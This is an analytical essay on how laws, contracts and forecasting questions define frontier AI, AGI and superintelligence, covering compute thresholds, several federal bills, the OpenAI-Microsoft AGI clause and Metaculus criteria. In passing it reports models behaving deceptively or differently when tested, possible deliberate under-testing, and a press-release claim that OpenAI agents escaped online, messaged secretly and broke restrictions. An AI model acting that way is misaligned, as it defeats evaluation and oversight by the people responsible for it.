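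It is hard to find anyone in this chain who made a new argument for 10^26. The Center for Data Innovation says that the definitions have no strong technical basis, and that no model on the market had passed 10^26 when Biden's order introduced it. The first to pass it was Grok 3, in February 2025. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored SB 53, came closest to giving a reason. He wanted duties to fall only on "a small number of well-resourced companies" and the most advanced models. A threshold of 10^26 did that in 2025. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 might have done so too, but legislators have to pick a number, and as with a speed limit, they can't prove that it is better than one slightly higher or lower.

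Legislators were willing to change the other numbers. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that the revenue needed to count as a large developer under SB 53 rose from $100 million to $500 million in response to the bill's opponents. The bill also lost a provision that covered some models below the computation threshold. In the Great American AI Act draft, a company needs $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act defines a large developer as one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and a very large developer as one with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

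Perhaps revenue thresholds attracted more argument because companies could see at once what they would cost. A company knows whether it earned $300 million last year. In 2025, few companies were near the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so few had a reason to contest it.

### What the count leaves out

Regulators count computation because it roughly tracks a model's ability. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) explains their reasoning that more computation tends to produce a more sophisticated model, and that a model that can do many things can also malfunction or help criminals in many ways. But ability also depends on other factors, and as training methods improve, models at a fixed computation threshold gradually become more capable.

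Reinforcement learning also complicates the definitions. In this stage of training, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good scores. Earlier definitions usually counted only the initial training, but California's also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is an improvement, since much recent progress has come from those stages.

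It also raises a new question about which computation to count. The computer does about two operations per parameter per token while a model produces attempts, and it does the other four only for attempts the model learns from. "Computing for" reinforcement learning seems to include attempts the model doesn't learn from. The definition doesn't mention training text written by a different model, which can also take a lot of computation to produce. The threshold is exact, but the rule for counting toward it still has open texture, so a company near the threshold could in good faith reach two different totals for the same model.

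The threshold doesn't count computation that happens when people use a model, though reasoning models often do better with more time to work through a problem before answering. Changing the harness, the software around the model, can also improve results. A different harness greatly raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without adding to its training total. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the model a poor target for regulation because dangerous abilities increasingly come from the whole system, but it adds that regulating the uses of AI can be even more burdensome.

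Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large model's answers, is probably the most serious gap. Suppose the large model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the small one took 10^25. The small one may inherit much of the large one's ability, but under California's law only the large one is a frontier model. If the same company made both, it is a frontier developer and has some duties because of the large model. If a different company made the small one, it may have none. New York's legislators had written a provision to address this problem, but they dropped it when they matched their law to California's.

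Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all of this and still reasonably argue that officials need something they can check early. Rijo describes computation as "easy to count and hard to fake". A company can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model whose abilities could be tested. California's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only begun training a model but intends to pass the threshold.

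Tests of finished models also have problems, because their results depend on the harness and on how hard the testers try. As Adams and colleagues note, a company might test too little, deliberately or not, and researchers have already caught models behaving deceptively under evaluation. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could get a low test score much more easily than it could hide a data centre.

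This reply is convincing if the threshold only decides which models to examine more closely, because the examination can correct a crude measure's mistakes.

### The argument over the line in 2026

In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation proposed replacing fixed numbers with a definition based on the abilities that make catastrophes more likely. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, to write the definition in consultation with companies and update it regularly. The proposal cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that the threshold of 10^26 training operations, which legislators set to cover a handful of models, will cover about 30 notable models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

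The proposal correctly separates danger from computation, but it then makes the category depend partly on rank by keeping it focused on a "relatively small number of models". If 200 models in 2030 could each help someone attack a power grid, a definition based on dangerous abilities would cover all of them, while one designed to cover few models would have to leave most of them out. CAISI could also change the definition between the start of a model's training and its release, so companies would get less notice.

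David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argued that a proposed compute threshold would cover too many companies. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill from Anthropic, as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports. The draft treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Sacks asked whether that was still the frontier and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces. On 30 November he argued that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold.

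He is right that 10^25 is no longer the frontier in the ordinary sense. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models from 12 developers trained with at least that much compute. Twelve developers are far from most of Silicon Valley, but the number will keep growing as computing gets cheaper, so his "eventually" is fair.

But this doesn't show that the threshold is too low. Without the word "frontier", the question is whether a company that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP should have to pay for safety checks. That depends on what such a model can do and what the checks cost. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A startup with a harmless model wouldn't have it blocked, but might spend a lot of money showing that it was harmless. If a 10^25 FLOP model could help someone cause that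 much harm, the public would have little reason to care that another model was 100 times larger.

Three federal bills were competing by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The differences are in how they would do it:

- The FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan revised after introducing the July version with Obernolte, relies on independent organisations to assess developers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
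- Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast a company increases its models' abilities.

Of these, the July text of FRONTIER has the most familiar definition. It uses California's 10^26 threshold and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it, in nearly the same words as California's law. The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it, so it couldn't respond if smaller models became dangerous. The sponsors of SAFE AI gave no number when they announced their outline in November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes". Hashim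 and colleagues compare the three bills by the powers they would create, but don't discuss how any of them defines a frontier model.

The threshold will matter more if one of these bills passes. In California, a developer that crosses 10^26 operations has to publish some documents and report serious incidents. Under a licensing law like MONITOR, a developer above the threshold couldn't release its model without permission. A threshold that is tolerable in a transparency law could be a bad one for licensing, so drafters who copy it ought to justify it again.

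### Which kind of stalling?

There is some evidence that the argument over the 10^26 threshold stopped before anyone had settled it. Legislators in several places copied the number while rewriting much of what surrounded it. Adams and colleagues also noticed that critics attacked the threshold in SB 53 less vocally than earlier ones, probably, they thought, because similar thresholds had by then appeared in other prominent legislation. That roughly fits the complaint that fixed definitions stall debate. But they also suggest that critics may reasonably have decided to wait for one of the regular reviews SB 53 provides for. Either way, a year after California enacted the number, people were arguing about thresholds again in Congress, in think tanks and on social media.

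The numbers also didn't turn the argument into one about words. Because the draft named a figure, Sacks could say that it was 100 times too low, and other people could count the models above it, even though his question about "the frontier" sounds like one about wording. If the draft had said only "the most advanced models", he and Anthropic might have agreed on the wording while meaning completely different things by it.

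The evidence better supports the charge that definitions stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. The 2019 defence definition is a clear example. Its breadth made sense for organising a department's budget, but drafters copied it into regulatory bills where that reason didn't apply. California's 10^26 threshold still picks out a small number of advanced models, but it soon won't if Epoch's projections are right. The $500 million revenue test will still confine the strictest duties to large companies, so the law may still serve Wiener's aim after the threshold he chose no longer does.

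Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is more outdated. Models above it are presumed to rival the most advanced ones. That would have been fair in March 2023, when GPT-4 became the first known model to reach 10^25. Leading models are now around 10^27, so the presumption must be wrong for many of the models it covers, and their developers have to rebut it. The threshold was still 10^25 in October 2026.

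Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP would again limit it to the most advanced models, but it might also exempt dangerous ones. GPT-4 is no safer than it was in 2023, and better training methods let a developer using 10^25 FLOP today build a considerably more capable model than was possible then. Crossing 10^25 FLOP is mostly no longer a sign that a model is among the most advanced, but the danger such models pose may be a stronger reason to regulate them than it was when legislators chose the number.

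## What happens when a law or a contract depends on AGI or superintelligence?

An official can ask a developer whether training a model took more than 10^26 operations. No similar count determines whether a system is AGI, so anyone who writes the term into a law or a contract has to decide how fully to define it. Congress has used the term in a statute without defining it, and members of both parties have proposed definitions of superintelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft tied valuable rights to AGI for almost seven years, then stopped doing so.

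### A committee on an undefined subject

Section 1535 of the US defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its co-chairs are the Secretary's deputy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) reproduces text that gives the committee six duties, four of which mention AGI. The committee must write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that "approach or achieve" AGI. It must also analyse which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and plan how to defend against their use of it. The other two duties concern the department's own use of AI and refer to "advanced or general purpose" AI.

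The section defines only two terms. "Artificial intelligence" has the broad meaning from the 2019 defence act. "Innovation ecosystem" means a regional network of companies, universities and government bodies, and it matters only for choosing some of the committee's members.

The drafters of the final act had a definition of AGI available. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a forerunner, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". It defined AGI as systems that could potentially "match or exceed human intelligence" in most kinds of cognitive task. The final act kept the bill's definition of "innovation ecosystem" word for word but dropped the one for AGI. It also removed AGI from the committee's name and from the duties about the department's own use of AI. Perhaps the drafters wanted officers to be able to plan for powerful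 systems without first deciding whether any of them was AGI.

This does little harm when a committee's only job is to study. No company owes a duty or faces a fine under section 1535 because of what AGI means. The committee may also study systems that only approach AGI, so it rarely needs to decide where AGI begins. Greg Brockman has said that GPT-6 Astra may qualify as AGI. Whether or not he is right, the committee can include Astra in its strategy for the department as "advanced" AI.

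The missing definition could cause trouble in the report to Congress. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, says people commonly understand AGI as AI that could automate most of the work that now requires human thinking, and cites the dropped definition in support. But a system might meet the dropped definition years before it meets the common one, because it could match people on most cognitive tasks well before it was reliable enough to take over their jobs. Suppose the committee reports that no adversary is likely to achieve AGI before 2032. If the committee meant AI that could automate most jobs, a senator who thought it meant AI that could match people on most cognitive tasks would be reassured without good reason.

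The committee could avoid this by defining the term in its report or, better, by making a separate estimate for each meaning. If its members argue about the word instead of the substance, that will be the second kind of stalling, but the lack of a fixed definition will have caused it. The section expires at the end of 2027, which limits the damage unless drafters of a later law with penalties borrow the undefined term.

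### Defining superintelligence in order to ban it

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. OpenAI released Astra the same day, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) pointed out.

In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as an AI system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition would also cover a system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and one that could disempower humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

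The first part of this definition is much looser than the usual one. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that superintelligence generally means AI that surpasses AGI. Under Rounds's bill, a system counted as AGI only if it had the potential to match people across *most* cognitive tasks. A system that matched people across a broad range of tasks, but not most, could therefore be superintelligence under Sanders and Casar's definition without being AGI under Rounds's.

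A prosecutor could reasonably argue that Astra met this standard at its release. Astra could draft a tax return, lay out a circuit board and help improve a result in mathematics, and the summary doesn't specify which humans a system has to match or how many tasks make a broad range. The prosecutor could also cite the wording about easy modification, since changing Astra's harness was enough to raise its ARC-AGI-3 score sharply.

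People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that already existed. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and an engineer at OpenAI could fairly have argued that this one was too vague.

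The sponsors were not consistent at first. A press release from the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), describes the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", a higher standard than matching it. The two lawmakers had settled on the higher standard by the time they unveiled the bill on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The Associated Press story in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), also has "exceeds" where the summary had "match or exceed".

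Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had defined the same word a year earlier in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025), a system counts as superintelligent only if it operates by itself for long periods in open-ended environments, matches or exceeds people across most domains, and could modify itself to get around human control.

| Proposal | Term | Comparison with people | Other requirements | Consequence |
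|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds, July 2025 | AGI | Potential to match or exceed them across most cognitive tasks | Not a narrow system | A committee studies it |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025 | Superintelligence | Matches or exceeds them across most domains | Long autonomous operation; potential to modify itself to escape control | The Department of Energy assesses the risk of it |
| Sanders and Casar, summary of 3 September 2026 | Superintelligence | Matches or exceeds them across a broad range of domains or tasks | None | Ban |
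| Sanders and Casar, bill of 23 September 2026 | Superintelligence | Exceeds them in most domains or tasks | None | Ban |

(Under both Sanders and Casar versions, a system that could disempower humanity would count even if it failed the comparison with people.)

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has the harshest consequence of the proposals, but it started with the loosest definition of superintelligence. They had less need for a careful one because no company's duties under the bill depend on the word. Developers would have to hand over their models and data for testing if they passed 10^26 operations, and would pay at least $1 million a day if they refused. Even years of argument about what superintelligence is wouldn't delay those tests. The Department of Energy would then assess whether AI systems could become superintelligent and recommend what to do, with nationalization among the options.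 MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from a research institute that wants to prevent superintelligence, praises the bill as a first step but notes that developers wouldn't have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally.

Sanders and Casar's bill also relies on a number for its pause. According to Stan, the pause applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations and lasts until the new department has its staff and rules. During the pause, a developer above that threshold would have to stop whether or not its system was superintelligent. The definition of superintelligence would matter most for existing systems and for any that companies wanted to build afterward.

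### Does the ban cover existing models?

In November Del Schlangen objected even to the stricter wording, arguing in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

The sponsors' account gives this objection some support. Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to modify their own functions. In the press release, Sanders's office said that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had got onto the internet on their own in July, sent each other secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. The office also said that AI had recently helped create new viruses, and that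 this showed it could help develop bioweapons. If those descriptions are accurate, existing models have at least two of the precursor characteristics, even if they are nowhere near beating people in most domains.

How much this matters depends on what the bill does with the list. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for, which is much milder than a ban. A regulator can reasonably watch every model that can deceive people, but banning them all would ban most useful chatbots, since a system that can write a convincing villain can probably also lie.

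People are still arguing about the bill, so the debate has not stalled in the first sense. The sponsors raised their standard within three weeks of announcing it, and critics were still attacking the bill two months later. There is little sign of the second kind of stalling either, because most of the disagreement is about what the government should do. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill because they feared a catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted something more measured. Casar said others objected to a domestic pause without an international agreement. Schlangen's objection is closer to an argument about wording, but it is worth having because it concerns who might go to prison.

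A fixed definition might have helped that week. President Trump told the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". By that definition, Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would cover all AI.

### Must a ban wait for the catastrophe?

Some campaigners define what they want to ban by its result, for example as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The 2025 essay *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that such a rule would be useless because it couldn't apply until the harm had happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

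The lawyer would instead ban the steps that lead there, as the law does elsewhere. Under European data protection law, a company can owe a fine for poor security even if nobody has broken in. American export law punishes a company that supplies restricted software without a licence, whatever it intended. The lawyer suggests, only as illustrations, thresholds for an AI system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

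The essay's main model is nuclear arms control, which relies on numbers such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. This comparison is looser than the essay suggests. International inspectors use the two weights to plan their checks, and countries may legally own much more. The missile figures come from an informal agreement among exporting countries. Still, these numbers give inspectors and exporters something definite to look for long before anyone sets off a bomb, and the lawyer wants the same for AI.

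The claim that an outcome-based rule always comes too late goes too far. "Could lead to extinction" describes what a system can do now, just as "explosive" describes a substance that hasn't exploded. The second part of the Sanders and Casar definition, being able to disempower humanity, also describes an ability, so an official could in principle apply it in time. But it would be hard to prove that a system has that ability. Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government by letting it try, so the official would have to infer the answer from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers and hiding what it is doing. These are the lawyer's precursors, so the advice is good even though the argument for it is slightly overstated.

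But AI precursors are harder to measure than plutonium. Models have behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested, whereas an inspector's presence doesn't change how much plutonium weighs. A definition based on precursors can also cover too much, which is the problem with Casar's list.

A blogger writing as tsvibt (2024), in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, had asked which objections to a ban were fatal, and whether a fuzzy definition was one of them, since courts apply fuzzy terms all the time. The lawyer replied that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but may not survive a mistake about AGI. People also stay well away from anything that might count as murder because they fear prison. If a ban on AGI carried only fines, as the EU's AI Act does for the practices it prohibits, companies would treat the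 fines as a business expense and work right up to the edge of the definition, as multinational companies do with tax law.

The threat of prison in the Sanders and Casar bill partly makes up for an unclear definition, because an engineer who could get 20 years has good reason to avoid anything the bill might prohibit. But the same threat makes the unclear definition less fair to the engineer, and it may discourage harmless research that is close to what the bill prohibits. A bill like this therefore needs a clear definition even more than one with fines does.

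Another reply was that campaigners don't have to write the statute. In the exchange headed *Most “AGI ban” proposals define AGI by outcome*, a reader pointed out that people in the United States had campaigned for an "assault rifle ban", while the law itself had details such as a 10-round limit on newly made magazines. The lawyer agreed that campaigns can focus on extinction, but thought that advocates need a better answer when a lawmaker asks for specifics. The lawyer's point seems right, and it applies to the Sanders and Casar summary because lawmakers published that loose definition.

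The same gun law let people own and transfer magazines made before it took effect. Congress could similarly address Schlangen's objection by exempting existing models. But the sponsors already consider some of those models dangerous, so they would be unlikely to accept this.

### OpenAI and Microsoft's AGI clause

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. This condition suited OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, because no single investor would control AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but that definition was too loose for a contract worth billions of dollars. Willison (2026) traces the later history of the arrangement in *Tracking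 the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had later adopted a more exact definition in an unpublished 2023 agreement. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

This definition is absurd as an account of intelligence, because a brilliant system might never qualify if competitors sold equally brilliant ones cheaply, while a mediocre system with a monopoly might qualify. It makes more sense as a contract term, since Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's technology could repay its early investors in full. Popper approved of this kind of definition, in which "AGI" is just a short label for technology that can earn that much. But it wasn't fully operational, because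 the test was whether OpenAI's systems were *able* to generate the profits, so someone might have had to forecast the earnings of a newly released product.

The profit test also didn't fit the clause's original purpose. If that purpose was to keep a uniquely powerful technology out of one investor's hands, Microsoft's rights should have ended once the technology became powerful enough. Under the reported test, Microsoft could have kept its rights to an extremely powerful system until that system made enough profit. This is some evidence for the third kind of stalling, in which a term stays in force after the reasons for it have gone, though by then the clause had a new purpose, to protect the investors.

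In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel could have protected Microsoft from a premature declaration, but it would still have needed a standard to apply. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same, but they didn't give the definition.

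Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the AGI clause. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman confirmed in September that the term no longer triggered anything.

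### Why did they give up on AGI?

One explanation is that nobody could have determined whether a system was AGI. The companies had relied first on a sentence about economically valuable work, then on a sum of money, then on a panel, and finally on dates, which leave almost nothing to dispute. OpenAI said the new agreement gave both sides "greater predictability". The need for predictability was growing, because in 2019 neither company expected to argue soon about whether a product was AGI, but just over four months after the amendment, OpenAI's president was saying that its new model might be AGI.

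But the two companies had worked with this problem for almost seven years, and in February they had reaffirmed the definition. There is no sign that OpenAI ever declared AGI under the contract or that the panel had to rule. Some cases were also easier than others, since any sensible panel could have decided that GPT-4 did not outperform people at most economically valuable work.

The other explanation is that the companies' bargaining positions had changed. In April they renegotiated much more than the AGI clause. Microsoft's licence stopped being exclusive, and OpenAI became free to sell all its products through any cloud provider. The total revenue that OpenAI shares with Microsoft is now capped, and Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI was also heading for a public listing at the end of 2026, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to the University of Western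 Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. Investors want to know how much of its revenue a company must share, and for how long.

The companies probably acted both because AGI was hard to judge and because their bargaining positions had changed. The first reason alone wouldn't have required them to change the payments, and the second alone wouldn't have required them to replace the AGI clause with dates, but they did both. The change in bargaining positions better explains the timing. OpenAI gave up the chance that an early declaration of AGI would free it from Microsoft, in exchange for getting much of that freedom immediately. The difficulty of judging AGI better explains why they chose dates over another definition. They had begun to do so in October, when they set a 2030 limit on the research rights in case the panel hadn't verified AGI by then.

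The clause is poor evidence for the first kind of stalling, because it didn't stop anyone from arguing about AGI and the companies revised it several times. After they removed it, no one had a contractual reason to argue about the term.

### Did Musk's lawsuit turn on the meaning of AGI?

For a while, it seemed that a court might have to decide what AGI is. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued it in February 2024. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reports that he asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and was therefore outside Microsoft's licence. In a new complaint that August, which legalpdf reproduces in *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, he argued first that the licence was void. If it was valid, he wanted the court to rule that GPT-4, GPT-4o and OpenAI's next models were AGI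 and that Microsoft had no right to them.

The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found on 18 May that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether any model was AGI.

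Even if Musk had sued in time, the jury probably wouldn't have had to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, the remaining questions were whether OpenAI's founders had misused his donations and broken their promises to him to enrich themselves. A ruling on AGI would also have made little difference to Microsoft, because it and OpenAI had removed the term from their agreement three weeks before the verdict.

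So we can't tell from the case whether a court could apply a definition of AGI. The case ended with the question unsettled, as in the first kind of stalling, but the cause was a filing deadline.

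## What happens to a forecast when its terms are fixed in advance?

A court could resolve Musk's lawsuit without deciding whether GPT-4 was AGI, but a forecasting site that asks people to predict when AGI will arrive must eventually announce an answer and score everyone. The question's writer may choose tests in 2020 for a machine that arrives in 2030.

### What exact questions made possible

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. They thought claims about the future were "often frustratingly vague", so they included dates and numbers. For example, the largest AI company in the story earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. People could check that figure when the month came. Anthropic was then earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone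 underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Many came from a panel he joined in August 2025, in which AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and members of the public answered the same questions.

| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
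| Best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, by METR's measure | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more bullish than most people on both tests but was still much too cautious. Because the questions were exact, he could work out why. He had assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might slow down again, and he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts then improved. His March 2025 essay on whether AGI would arrive by 2030 included some looser numbers, which made it harder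 to learn from. Looking back, he could say only that about three were on track and "three or four" were too slow.

His conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI depends on which questions one counts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 points too low. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, overestimated 2025 progress on nearly every benchmark she was asked about but badly underestimated AI revenue.

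The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one in September 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even that summer, top forecasters put the chance of this happening in 2026 at only 5%. Their Brier score for that question is 0.90, whereas an uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

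One bad score doesn't prove much, since things with a 5% chance happen about one time in 20. Todd's evidence is stronger because most of the misses were in the same direction. But it is weaker than the number of questions suggests, because one better model can raise maths results, programming results and revenue together.

### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Checking a FrontierMath score only requires looking up a number. The forecasting site Metaculus has tried to make the arrival of AGI nearly as easy to check. In January 2020, Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users when a single system would pass four tests, in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. That August, Barnett (2020) posted a harder version, *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

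| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test, with images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Knowledge and language | Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Average 90% on exam questions from many subjects |
| Technical skill | Match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
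| Action | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

In a Turing test, a program has to convince judges that it is human. Winograd schemas are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where a program has to work out what "it" refers to.

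By February 2026 the weaker question seemed almost settled. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, thought AI had passed three of its four tests. He said GPT-3 had passed the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test, which left only the Atari game.

But those are three different models, and the question requires one system that can do everything. A later model could surely manage all three, but the SAT test also requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Companies train models on much of the internet and rarely publish what was in the data. So even if a model answered every SAT question correctly, there might be no way to show that it had met this condition.

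The Atari game is a surprising obstacle in 2026, given what models have done in other games. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May and that one of Anthropic's Fable models finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June, in about 50 hours. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people. These results don't prove that a model could explore all 24 rooms, because the skulls in *Montezuma's Revenge* keep rolling while the player decides what to do, and *Pokémon* has no such time pressure. It may also be that few people with access to the best models care about a game from 1984.

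The stronger question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is still open. In early December 2026, the estimate from about 1,900 forecasters was 15 April 2030. Models passed 90% on the exam questions in 2024, and the programming problems should be easy for a model that does well on much harder ones. Somebody has to stage the other two tests, and Astra has no well-known result on either. An AI company has little reason to stage the Turing test, since it would have to train its model to lie about being a machine, and most companies train their models not to.

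Even these criteria leave room for judgment. A robot must assemble the car "satisfactorily", and a single Turing test is enough if the site's administrators consider it well designed. They will have to decide, for example, whether it is fair for a judge to identify the machine by its refusal to give bomb-making instructions.

### From four tests to "the date of AGI"

The web address of the stronger question includes the phrase "date of artificial general intelligence". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* summarises it as tracking predictions of when AGI "will be achieved", and lists the criteria, including the model car, further down the page. Somebody who reads only the summary will learn that forecasters expect AGI in about 2030, but they predicted when a system will have passed four particular tests and somebody will have announced it.

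That date could be too late, because a system that could do any office job would be AGI on the common definition even if it couldn't build a model Ferrari. The date could also be too early, because a system might pass all four tests and still be unable to hold down a job for a month. The creator of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small play-money market, promised to settle it by whether the winning system felt like AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that it wouldn't, though there were too few of them for this to mean much.

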